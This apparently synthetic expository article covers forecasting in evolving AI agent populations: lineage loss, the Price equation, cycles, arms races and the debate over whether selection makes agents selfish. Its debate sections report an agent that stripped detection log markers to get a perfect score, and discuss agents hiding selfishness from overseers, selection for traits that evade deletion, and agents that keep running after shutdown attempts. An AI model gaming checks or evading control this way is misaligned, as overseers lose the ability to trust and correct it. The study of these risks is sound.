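# Forecasting macro-level regularities of evolving populations of AI agents

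## What is forecast when a population of AI agents evolves

An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal over several steps. It might trade, write software or answer a company's customers with little supervision. People who run many agents tend to copy the ones that do well, change the copies a little and switch off the ones that do badly, so the population can evolve. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. A forecaster may want to predict which agent will do best, or may look for a macro-level regularity, which is a pattern in some population-wide quantity that recurs across runs even when the individual agents differ. Such a regularity can be predictable even when the most successful agent is not.

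Suppose an operator keeps twenty equally good agents. At each step the operator removes one at random and fills the gap with a copy of one of the nineteen survivors, also chosen at random. Nobody can do better than guess which of the twenty founders will become the ancestor of the whole population. By symmetry each has a 1 in 20 chance, and Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, derive the same 1/N for a population of any size N. Yet it is certain that some founder will. A founding lineage that loses its last member can never return, so the number of lineages only falls, and it goes on falling until one remains. With N agents this takes (N − 1)² removals on average, which is 361 for twenty agents. (In the version that Alexandre and colleagues use, a removed agent's own copy may take its place, and the average is N(N − 1) = 380.)

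The figure of 361 comes from tracing the ancestry of the agents alive now backwards in time. When k separate lines remain, two of them join one step further back if the newest copy and its parent both lie on those lines. This holds for k(k − 1) of the N(N − 1) equally likely pairings of copy and parent, so two lines join with probability k(k − 1)/[N(N − 1)] per removal. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009), a survey of the mathematics of ancestry, gives the same rate in continuous time. The average wait for each joining is the inverse of its probability, and the waits from k = 20 down to k = 2 add up to 361 removals. The wait when only two lines are left averages 190 removals, more than half the total.

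The same probability gives an approximation for the number of founding lineages that survive after s removals:

k = 1 / [1 − (1 − 1/N) exp(−s / (N(N − 1)))]

In words, the number of lineages falls at a pace set by the number of pairs that could still join. Pairs are plentiful at the start, so lineages vanish quickly; later there are few, and the decline slows to a crawl. The formula treats k as a quantity that slides down smoothly from N, although in truth it drops by whole steps at random moments. That makes it a little too high, because random variation in k raises the average number of pairs above what the average k alone would suggest. For twenty agents the error is small:

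| Removals | Lineages left, by the formula | Lineages left, exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| 48 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 361 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

How the operator replaces agents also matters. If it replaces many at once, several lineages can join in a single step. *Distortion of genealogical properties when the sample is very large* (Bhaskar, Clark and Song, 2013) gives exact lineage counts for a model that replaces everyone in each generation. Lineages traced back from a sample about as large as the population disappeared faster than under the standard theory, in which only two can join at a time.

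### Strategy, fitness and the neutral model

A strategy is the rule, prompt or program that determines how an agent acts in a given situation. Many agents can share one strategy, so it can spread even as individual agents that use it are added and removed. The population is the set of agents that compete for the same places, customers or computing budget, so adding a copy of one agent leaves less for the others.

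Fitness is the expected rate at which a type of agent is copied or retained relative to the others. The glossary of *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) matches the biological term "differential reproductive success" to developers evaluating candidate models or agents and keeping some of them. An agent can be fit for reasons other than quality, such as being cheap to run or being the default in a popular product. Natural selection acts only if differences in fitness come from variation that copies inherit.

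The winner is hard to predict even when one founder is fitter than the others. If one of the twenty founders has a 10% higher copying rate, the formula that Alexandre and colleagues derive gives it about an 11% chance of taking over, roughly double the chance of an average founder.

Often a strategy's fitness depends on how common the other strategies are, and biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The standard description of it is the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population average:

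dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [fᵢ(x) − φ(x)], where φ(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ(x)

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ(x) is its payoff when the population has the composition x, and φ(x) is the average payoff. For example, agents that hunt for mispriced goods might earn 1 − x when their share of the population is x, because each new hunter leaves fewer bargains for the others, while ordinary traders always earn 0.4. Hunters spread when they earn more than 0.4 and decline when they earn less, so their share settles at 60% from any mixed starting point. The equation does not predict which agents will be hunters. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes such stylised models as attractive because they drop the detail of individual interactions to capture the macroscopic effect.

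The replicator equation also leaves out chance. If all payoffs are equal, the bracket is zero and no share ever changes. But in a finite population, such as the twenty agents, one lineage eventually takes over even when payoffs are equal. The equation misses this because it describes selection in a population so large that chance averages out. A neutral model describes copying and variation without selection, so lineages spread or disappear by chance. Anyone who claims that selection produced a pattern has to show that the neutral model would not also have produced it.

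Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built such a baseline with real language-model agents. They ran populations of twenty agents that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before any task. In the neutral condition, they removed two agents at random every round, and a language model created each replacement by rewriting the prompt of a randomly chosen parent. By the last of 25 rounds, after 48 removals, ten runs retained an average of 6.7 founding lineages. This is about two standard errors above the neutral model's exact average of 5.9. The difference is tolerable because the experiment removed agents in pairs and so did not quite follow the model.

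Two further conditions of the experiment added selection by removing agents that went bankrupt and copying profitable ones. In the first, a market charged agents for the length of their output. Turnover was almost the same as in the neutral condition, but only 1.3 lineages survived on average, and in eight of ten runs all the remaining agents descended from a single founder. Under neutral copying, the chance of this after 48 removals is below one in a thousand per run. In the second, a market fined agents for wrong answers, and 5.1 lineages survived on average. Bankruptcies were rarer in this market, with about 19 removals per run, after which neutral copying should leave about ten lineages. Comparing the 5.1 with the neutral condition's 6.7 would hide part of the effect of selection, so the baseline has to match the turnover of the case it is compared with.

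A neutral baseline can also drift in one direction. In the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% although nothing rewarded it. With ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but it may well reflect the rewriting model's tendency to produce more elaborate prompts. Within a single lineage, selection can act on some traits while others drift. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) follows a line of self-copying models that cut the computation per copy more than 20,000-fold, while the story they carried, which was not under selection, drifted away from the original. The story is much harder to forecast than the computation per copy.

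### Stratification, cycles and arms races

Stratification is a lasting unequal distribution of success, resources or influence. Common measures include the share held by the top few and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a tournament between language models and classic strategies in a repeated game. One run began with twelve strategies and two agents for each. By the fifth phase, four strategies had died out. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats a move that paid off and otherwise switches, had six agents, and Grim Trigger, which stops cooperating for good after one betrayal, had five. The Gini coefficient of agents per strategy had risen from 0 to 0.49.

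Whether that counts as stratification depends on whether it lasts, and five phases are too few to tell. A forecast of stratification would also need to include persistence, the chance that a member of the top tenth at one date is still there at a later one. If rank today doesn't predict rank next year, the population is unequal but not stratified. A claim of stratification by merit would also be weaker if neutral copying produced the same inequality. In the neutral runs of Pilgrim and colleagues, chance alone gave the largest founding lineage an average of 32% of the final population, against an equal share of 5%.

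Inequality among agents can differ from inequality among the people or firms that own them. If twenty agents earn the same amount, and one firm owns sixteen of them while four other owners have one each, the Gini coefficient is 0 across agents and 0.6 across owners. Earnings can also be concentrated in a few agents but spread evenly across owners, if each owner has one of those agents. A firm may even keep its market position while replacing all its agents every month. Han and colleagues note that models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although agents with a common owner may act together, and they suggest models with separate levels for agents and organisations. A forecast of stratification should state which level it refers to, because most experiments measure inequality among agents, while most public concern is about inequality among owners.

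In a cycle, strategies or population sizes rise and fall repeatedly and no type stays ahead, as in a population that plays rock-paper-scissors. The period and the order of succession can be measured from each strategy's share over time. Random drift also makes shares rise and fall, but in a cycle A gives way to B, B to C and C to A far more often than the reverse, while under drift the steps run equally often in both directions. A forecast of cycles is wrong if the shares settle at a constant mix, like the 60% of bargain hunters above, or if one strategy takes over permanently.

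In an arms race, two or more sides each get better against the other because the other has improved. Results of current contests are a poor guide to whether this is happening. If fraudsters and fraud detectors improve at the same pace, the detection rate stays flat, just as it would if neither had changed. It is more useful to test agents from different dates against each other, pairing today's attackers with last year's defenders and last year's attackers with today's defenders. If the newer side does better than its predecessor did in both pairings, both sides have improved, but not necessarily because of each other. This is a serious problem with AI agents, since both sides may simply have moved to the same better underlying model. To check, researchers can freeze the defenders, let the attackers keep evolving, and compare their rate of improvement with that of attackers whose opponents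 also evolve. If the attackers improve just as fast against frozen defenders, there was no arms race.

### What makes a statement a forecast

A forecast can be checked only if it specifies a quantity, a time by which the answer will be known, a probability or an interval, and a baseline that it is supposed to beat. The statement "there will be arms races" cannot be proved wrong, because some pair of opponents will do something that looks like an arms race.

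Suppose an online marketplace archives its agents every month, among them sellers' agents that try to pass off fake goods and screening agents that try to stop them. The claim about arms races could then read as follows:

- In October 2028, that month's fraud agents will get past the screening agents of October 2027 at least twice as often as the fraud agents of October 2027 do.
- The screening agents of October 2028 will let through at most half as many of the 2027 fraud agents as the 2027 screeners do.
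- On each side, a parallel population that evolves against frozen opponents from October 2027 will make less than half of the corresponding gain.
- The probability that all of this holds is 65%.

A baseline forecaster might assume that both sides improve only as fast as language models in general, and arrive at 40%. A simple way to score the forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The bolder forecast scores 0.12 against the baseline's 0.36 if the event happens, and 0.42 against 0.16 if it does not. One event is little evidence of skill, so a forecaster would need to be scored on many.

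Much of the writing on AI evolution stops short of forecasts that can be scored. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish. To the objection that nobody knows how future AI will be built, he replies that people predicted lunar eclipses without fully understanding gravity. That is a fair reply, since a forecast can succeed without a complete theory of the mechanism, but eclipse tables gave dates that anyone could check. Hendrycks predicts a direction without giving a measure of selfishness, a date or a probability, so his forecast can't be scored, though the argument may still be right and may be worth acting on.

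A fair test also requires that the forecaster has not seen the answer. A language model asked in 2026 to "predict" 2024 may have been trained on text about 2024. To avoid this problem, *SocioVerse2* (2026), which simulates households and firms to estimate economic indices, tests on periods after the model's knowledge cutoff and limits each simulated month to information available at the corresponding real date. Its households and firms do not evolve, but the same precautions apply to populations that do.

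Forecasts can meet all these criteria and still differ greatly in difficulty, depending on whether they concern a type of outcome, a statistic or a date. In the population of twenty, the type of outcome is certain, because one lineage will take over. A statistic such as the number of lineages after 48 removals is fairly predictable, with a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2 between runs. The date of the takeover is much harder to forecast. Even though every rule of the model is known, an 80% interval runs from about 160 removals to about 625. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) is deliberately limited to types of outcome. It models 512 users who copy the AI assistants of more successful peers. The analysis, which the paper describes as "structural rather than predictive", identifies the states towards which such a population moves, but not how long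 a real one would take to reach them.

Predicting a calendar date also requires a forecast of turnover. The 361 removals could take an afternoon or a decade, depending on how quickly operators replace their agents. Turnover in turn depends on the rules the agents operate under. The two markets of Pilgrim and colleagues removed an average of 0.74 and 1.99 agents per round, so the same number of removals would take 2.7 times as many rounds in the slower market.

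## The conditions for evolution and whether AI agents meet them

Evolution by natural selection requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin listed in 1970. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote his list, which in plainer words is:

- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
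- **Heredity:** a parent's contribution to future generations correlates with that of its offspring, so fitness itself is heritable.

The list doesn't mention genes, so the conditions can also hold for languages, companies or software. Hendrycks words heredity more loosely than Lewontin, calling it retention and requiring only that later versions of an agent resemble earlier ones. Suppose agents inherit their writing style but owe their success to the customers they happen to get. Later versions then resemble earlier ones, and some agents spread faster than others, but selection doesn't change the population's style because the successful agents write no differently from the rest.

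### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, shows how the conditions combine. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

In this equation, z is an agent's value of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves in the next round, and Δz is the difference between the average trait of those copies and the agent's own. A bar marks a population average, and E is an average over the agents in the present round. The covariance, Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄, gives the effect of selection and is positive when agents with high values of the trait leave more copies. The other term gives the effect of transmission, which is how copies differ from their parents. The equation follows from the definition of an average. The trait's new average is E[w(z + Δz)]/w̄, and subtracting the old average z̄ leaves the two terms.

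For example, suppose four coding agents run 2, 4, 6 and 8 tests before they submit a program, an average of 5. The operator replaces them with four rewritten copies, none of the first agent, one each of the second and third, and two of the fourth. E(wz) is (0 + 4 + 6 + 16)/4 = 6.5 and w̄ is 1, so selection adds 1.5 tests. But the language model that rewrites the prompts tends to shorten them, and each copy runs one test fewer than its parent, so transmission subtracts 1. The new agents run 3, 5, 7 and 7 tests, an average of 5.5, which matches the predicted rise of 0.5. If each copy ran 1.5 fewer tests than its parent, the average would stay at 5, although the population met all three of Lewontin's conditions.

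Hendrycks points out that the equation contains no biology and requires only similarity between successive versions, not reproduction. This makes it very general, but its use in forecasting is limited because it is an identity that holds for any data, including data produced by luck. If the operator had drawn the four parents at random, the selection term would still have been 1.5 or more about 14% of the time. To predict the next round, a forecaster has to know how the operator will choose parents and how rewriting will change the copies.

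Hendrycks also invokes Fisher's fundamental theorem, according to which more varied populations adapt faster. Replacing the trait with the number of copies, w, gives a version of the theorem in which the selection term is Var(w)/w̄. This result is also less useful for predicting the future than it seems. When agents compete for a fixed number of places, the average number of copies per agent is 1 in every round. The transmission term must then exactly cancel the gain from selection, because the offspring of successful agents face better rivals than their parents did.

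### Populations that are Darwinian by degree

A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still differ greatly from a typical case of biological evolution. Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed placing populations along several dimensions, from marginal to paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution.

Fidelity of heredity is the accuracy with which copies reproduce their parents. It must be high enough to preserve improvements but low enough to allow new variants. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate of at most one in ten billion per base pair of DNA in organisms whose cells have a nucleus. They criticize Hendrycks for leaving open whether variation among AIs will come from copying errors or from designers. Digital copying is so accurate that variation is much more likely to come from designers and the language models they use for rewriting.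 Fidelity then depends on the mutation operator, which is whatever produces the changed copies.

The fitness landscape is continuous if similar agents have similar fitness. A lineage can then improve in small steps, and we can predict fairly well which agents will do well next from those that do well today. Such predictions fail if changing one line of a prompt can ruin an agent, or if engineers replace a design wholesale, as Boudry and Friederich expect them to do often in AI.

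Agents can also differ in how much their success depends on their intrinsic traits. An agent that spreads because its owner signed a distribution deal would lose its advantage if the deal ended. Its descendants inherit the advantage only while they have the same owner, so a forecaster should track the owner rather than the agent.

A further dimension is reproductive specialisation, the division between cells that produce offspring and cells that only build the body. Similarly, a developer may run a million instances of a model, none of which has descendants, and build the next model from a single stored version. What happens to an instance then has no effect on later generations. But if the developer trains the next model on what the instances did, their experience becomes heritable and the division no longer holds.

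Finally, Boudry and Friederich note that traits can pass between lineages as well as from parent to offspring, for example when companies borrow ideas from competitors. The more this happens, the more the lines of descent mix and the less natural selection explains. For forecasting, this means a trait can spread through the whole population without any lineage gaining share. If every developer adopts the same technique within a month, the technique reaches 100% adoption while market shares stay the same.

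### What AI lineages inherit

An agent can pass several parts on to a successor. Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, can be copied exactly, but changing them requires further training, which costs money. Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, can pass on behaviour without the weights. A prompt is text that a language model can rewrite in seconds. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the only inherited differences between agents were in their prompts.

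Memory consists of the notes that an agent keeps from earlier work. If the operator copies these as well, the new agent starts with what its parent learned. Biologists call such inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Tools and the program code around the model pass easily between unrelated lineages, since any developer who sees a useful tool can add it. Agents can also change this code themselves, as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* describes. Later generations in that system inherit the changes that do well in an evaluation.

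A population of agents can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for one part of the agents and fail them for another. If a hundred agents with different prompts all run on the same model, selection can change the prompts but not the weights, because the weights do not vary. When the provider releases a new model, all hundred agents change at once, and nobody could have predicted the change from the history of the prompts.

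Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, applies the conditions to whole trained models and their successors. On this view the training of a single model is development, like the growth of one organism, and evolution happens when developers build on some models and abandon others. Dalla Riva proves that lineages of models form a Darwinian population under four assumptions:

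- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or dataset.
- Through inherited changes, lineages come to differ in which states of the world their outputs tell apart.
- The more successful a lineage is in deployment, the more likely developers are to copy it, keep it or build on it.
- That success depends on how the whole model performs across its tasks.

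The proof is short because its assumptions already amount to Lewontin's conditions. The harder task is checking whether AI agents meet them. Inheritance is the easiest condition to observe, for instance in the model families on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

Predicting where such a population will go requires stronger assumptions. Dalla Riva assumes that fitness does not depend on how common other models are, that developers choose parents in proportion to fitness, and that the tasks stay roughly the same. Selection then moves the average towards models that preserve the distinctions the tasks reward, within the limits of the available mutations. Distillation, borrowing between laboratories and deliberate engineering can speed this up without changing where the population ends up. The outcome changes if fitness depends strongly on the mix of competitors, if the tasks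 shift quickly, or if engineers start to reward something else. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for very small laboratory models than for commercial markets.

An experiment with such small models produced weak but persistent selection towards lower error. The fluctuations were about as large as the theory predicts, with 96% of selection steps inside the 95% band. This supports the mathematics, but the selection rule was built into the experiment, so the result is not evidence of whether customers select models in the same way.

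Selection among models may also favor traits that training neglects. For example, whether a proof is valid has little effect on which word is likely to come next, so training a model to predict text only weakly pushes it to track validity. But validity may matter a great deal for benchmark scores and to customers. Forecasts of later models' traits should therefore consider how people decide which models to keep, as well as the training objective.

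### Whether selection makes agents selfish

Hendrycks argues that AI could become selfish because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. The main participants in the debate agree that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, or soon will, but they disagree about what follows.

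Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which also covers breeding, to show that AI meets the conditions, but he infers selfishness from examples of blind selection, such as lions that kill their rivals' cubs. Dogs also meet all three conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. The Price equation supports this objection because its selection term can be positive or negative. An operator who copied the coding agents with the fewest tests would have lowered the average.

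The conclusion therefore needs a further premise about who does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. They note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself in the wild. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes somewhat closer to doing this, although people still built the system and chose its tests. Domestication in this sense does not guarantee safety, because an army could select for the most lethal systems while keeping full control over which ones it copies.

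Hendrycks expects competition to weaken the breeders' control. He argues that a company that tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law will generally do better than one that tells its agent never to break it, because the first agent has more options. He also expects companies to cut back on oversight after months without a mistake, because oversight costs money. This can happen even if no one wants selfish agents, as long as each company wants to keep up with its rivals. Boudry and Friederich accept that markets can produce unintended outcomes but deny that this makes market selection blind, and they draw analogies with nuclear energy and aviation. Those analogies are reassuring only where failures are visible. Airlines and regulators can respond to a plane crash because everyone notices it, but an agent's dishonesty may go unnoticed for years.

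Intelligent agents might also hide their selfishness from the people who select them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, since an agent must already be selfish to have something to hide. They add that a Darwinian version would require selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. Their reply addresses agents with secret aims, but flawed tests can also reward bad behaviour in agents that have none. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one descendant earned a perfect score by removing the log markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use, which did not require it to be selfish beforehand. Whether such tricks accumulate depends on how quickly the designers notice them and repair the test.

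In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, where humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. They trust breeding less than Boudry and Friederich do, for two reasons given in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's statement about the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

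One reason is that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose an operator deletes 90% of all copies in every round and refills the population from the survivors. If one copy in a million has a heritable trait that lets it evade deletion, copies with this trait make up half the population after six rounds. A trait that raises the copying rate by 10% would need about 145 rounds to reach the same share. If the operator deletes 99% instead, the copies that evade deletion reach half the population in three rounds, so stricter but imperfect control strengthens the selection for escape. The calculation assumes that such a trait already exists and that the operator does nothing while it spreads. Stricter deletion also leaves fewer copies in which the trait could arise.

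The other reason is that AI breeders select for cognitive ability. Thousands of years of breeding made domesticated animals easier to control. According to the statement, breeders kept control over the animals' reproduction because the traits they selected for did not affect that control. Cognitive ability may well affect it, since a more capable system is better at deceiving its breeders. If developers copy agents only for their benchmark scores, the Price equation implies that selection will reduce controllability if agents with higher scores are harder to control, and increase it if they are easier to control. Researchers can check which is the case by calculating the covariance between benchmark scores and controllability in a population of agents.

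Boudry responded to *Evolvable AI* with a letter whose title calls AI "domesticated, not feral". He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thinks the paper overstates how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That may be a good reason to act now, but it is not evidence about how close uncontrolled evolution is, which was the point Boudry disputed.

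The dispute about timing is hard to settle without a measure of how far a population has moved from breeding towards an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction is useful but that regulators cannot apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks at the whole system around a model. Two candidate measures would be the share of new copies that no person approved and how long an agent keeps running after its operator tries to shut it down, and forecasters could put probabilities on either.

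In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, which Pilgrim and colleagues cite, Ramsey and Tao (2026) question the focus on selfishness. Several of the arguments for danger do not depend on it. The HUN-REN statement gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its hosts without intelligence. It also warns that efficient self-replicating systems would eventually divert resources that people need. A forecast of that danger could use the computing power or money that uncontrolled copies consume, which is easier to measure than selfishness.

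### When variation is directed

Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from. If engineers or the agents themselves try to make each copy better, the transmission term of the Price equation can be large and positive. The population can then improve even when every agent leaves the same number of copies. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models how much this speeds up improvement.

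In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, picking the first with an inherited probability f. In each generation, the first action succeeds with probability p, and otherwise the second succeeds. Only individuals that chose the successful action reproduce. The same action succeeds for everyone in a generation, so a lineage that always picks the action more likely to succeed dies out the first time the other one does. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when f = p, which splits its members between the actions in proportion to each action's probability of success.

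Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by deviating from this optimum. It equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

If p suddenly rises from 0.40 to 0.60 while most of the population stays at f = 0.40, the regret is 0.6 ln(1.5) + 0.4 ln(0.667) = 0.081 per generation. At that rate, a lineage that does not adjust halves in size relative to a well-adapted one about every nine generations.

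The paper compares three ways of adapting. Under Darwinian evolution behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, and the population adapts only because a small adapted lineage, initially one individual in 10,000, outgrows the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution the other lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap to the optimum in each generation, and passes on what it learned. Under agent-directed evolution it additionally generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. The average number of generations needed to cut the regret differs greatly:

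| Regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the adapted lineage starts out rare and needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. Each additional variant helps less than the last, because even the best one can close only half the gap.

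The ranking, with agent-directed evolution fastest and Darwinian slowest, holds in the long run if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ), where λ is the share of the gap that learning closes in each generation and Δ is the initial regret of the lineage that has to adapt. In the example the threshold is 0.078, and λ = 0.10 exceeds it. Learning has to be this fast because it makes the lineages more alike, which removes the differences that selection acts on. The long-run speed then depends on learning alone, which may be slower than selection would have been. But the condition matters only for very strict targets. With λ = 0.05 it fails, yet learning would still cut the regret to 1% in about 45 generations, while selection needs 145. When good variants start out rare, a forecaster can usually expect directed adaptation to be faster even if the condition does not hold.

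These results assume that the evaluator's target is correct. If the target is f = 0.50 when the optimum is 0.60, the searching lineage converges on 0.50. Its measured performance improves as quickly as before, but its true regret settles at 0.020, a quarter of the initial value, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. Selection can still correct the mistake because the adapted lineage keeps a small advantage, but starting from one in 10,000, that lineage would need roughly 450 generations to reach half the population. The model guarantees that it survives that long, whereas in a real market it could die out first.

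Where search is fast, the behaviour of agents a few generations from now depends mostly on what their evaluators reward rather than on the environment, and forecasters can often look up what the evaluators reward. The model assumes that every variant moves towards the evaluator's target, but real modifications often make an agent worse, so the times in the table are probably too short for agent-directed evolution. The model also leaves out how agents affect one another's success, so it can describe adaptation to a change in the environment but not cycles or arms races.

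### What each regularity requires

Stratification requires the least, because neutral copying alone concentrates a population in a few lineages. Selection can speed this up but isn't necessary. The inequality lasts only if success carries over from one period to the next, either through inheritance or because an owner keeps its position.

Cycles require the makeup of the population to affect how well its members do. If fitness does not depend on how common other strategies are, and the tasks stay the same, selection pushes the population towards one outcome, as in Dalla Riva's model, and the cycling stops. This feedback can come from frequency dependence or from an interaction between population sizes, as when predators become scarce after eating most of their prey. Seasonal demand can also make strategies rotate, but they would then follow the calendar even if the agents had no effect on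 each other.

An arms race requires reciprocal selection, in which each side's traits determine which of the other side's variants succeed. Both sides also need a continuing supply of new variants, or the race ends when one side runs out of improvements.

How breeders test their agents affects which regularities are possible. If they score every agent against the same fixed benchmark, an agent's fitness does not depend on the other agents, so the scoring should not produce cycles or arms races. Ranking agents by contests against each other makes both possible. In an ecosystem, agents usually compete for the same customers and resources, so some frequency dependence is likely from the start.

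| Regularity | Variation | Heredity | Selection | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratification | Differences in success, which may be due to luck | Success or position carries over between periods | Not necessary | Few changes of rank at the top |
| Cycles | Two or more types that persist or keep returning | Types keep their behaviour long enough to spread | Growth or copying that depends on success | Frequency dependence or an equivalent feedback |
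| Arms race | A continuing supply of new variants on both sides | Each side retains its improvements | Reciprocal, with each side selecting among the other's variants | Repeated contact between the two sides |

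## Models of when a population forms a ranking and when it cycles

When success depends on the mix of competitors, a population can cycle or settle into a ranking. The outcome depends on who beats whom, by how much, and how an operator uses wins to decide how many copies to make of each competitor. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example of cycling.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose that every agent in a large population plays rock, paper or scissors, earning 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. Let r, p and s be the shares of the three strategies. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so a rock player earns s − p on average against a random opponent. Every win is someone else's loss, so the population's average payoff is zero, and the replicator equation becomes:

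dr/dt = r(s − p), dp/dt = p(r − s), ds/dt = s(p − r)

The shares stay constant at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). From any other mix of all three strategies, they circle this point forever, because the growth rates s − p, r − s and p − r add up to zero, which keeps the product rps constant. This product is highest at the centre and zero wherever a strategy is missing, so all mixes with the same product lie on a closed loop around the centre.

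Close to the centre, the shares complete a rotation in 2π√3, or about 10.9, units of time. One unit is the time in which a strategy that always earned 1 would grow by a factor of about 2.7. Wider loops take longer. A rotation takes 11.3 units if each strategy's share peaks at 50%, and 14.9 if it peaks at 80%.

The same equations give the long-run average shares. After a full rotation, rock is back at its starting share, so its growth rate must have averaged zero. Since that rate is s − p, scissors and paper had the same average share. The same argument applies to the other growth rates, so each strategy's share averages one third, however wide the loop is.

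A forecaster can therefore predict the period from the size of the loop alone, and can predict the averages without knowing the size. The leader on a given date is much harder to predict. A forecaster who doesn't know where on the loop the population started can do no better than give each strategy a one in three chance. Even one who knows the starting point will lose track of the leader if the estimated period is slightly wrong. An error of 3% adds up to a third of a rotation after eleven rotations, so by then the forecast leader is wrong.

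The loops close only if a win pays exactly as much as a loss costs. If a win pays a and a loss costs b, the product changes at this rate:

d ln(rps)/dt = (a − b) [(r − p)² + (p − s)² + (s − r)²] / 2

The square bracket is positive everywhere except at the centre. If a win adds more to a strategy's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product rises and the shares spiral inwards until all three strategies are equally common. If it adds less, the product falls and the shares spiral outwards. Close to the centre, the swings shrink by 28% per rotation when a = 1.2 and b = 1, and grow by 39% when the two values are swapped.

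On an outward spiral, each strategy in turn makes up nearly the whole population, and for longer each time. A real population is finite, so eventually one strategy loses its last member. If scissors disappears, nothing beats paper, so paper takes over. We can predict that the cycling will end in a takeover, but not which strategy will win.

Updating agents in rounds also pushes the population outwards, even if a = b. Suppose each round multiplies a strategy's share by 1 plus h times its payoff. The three multipliers average 1, so unless they are all equal, their product is below 1 and rps falls. With h = 0.1, the swings near the centre widen by about 20% per rotation, and with h = 0.3, by about 72%. An operator who makes large replacements at long intervals is therefore more likely to lose strategies than one who makes small replacements often.

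New variants pull the population back towards the centre. When a fraction m of agents switches to a random strategy in each unit of time, the swings die out if m is greater than (b − a)/6, which is 3.3% for a = 1 and b = 1.2. If m is smaller, the population settles into a lasting cycle. Adding competitors can also end the cycle. *Effect of Parity in Cyclically Competing Communities* (2026) adds a fourth competitor and finds that two of the four can form a stable alliance, although cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors continue under some conditions.

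In all the three-strategy versions, paper follows rock, scissors follows paper and rock follows scissors for as long as the shares keep swinging. This order is therefore safer to forecast than the size or duration of the swings.

### Splitting a table of contests

Most real contests are partly a matter of skill and partly like rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show how to separate the two. First, subtract one half from each probability of winning, which gives a margin that is positive for the likely winner. An agent's rating is its average margin over the whole table, counting zero for a contest against itself. The difference between two agents' ratings is the transitive component of their contest, and whatever is left of the margin is the cyclic component. (The paper works with the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite for an agent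 that always wins, so the example below uses plain probabilities.)

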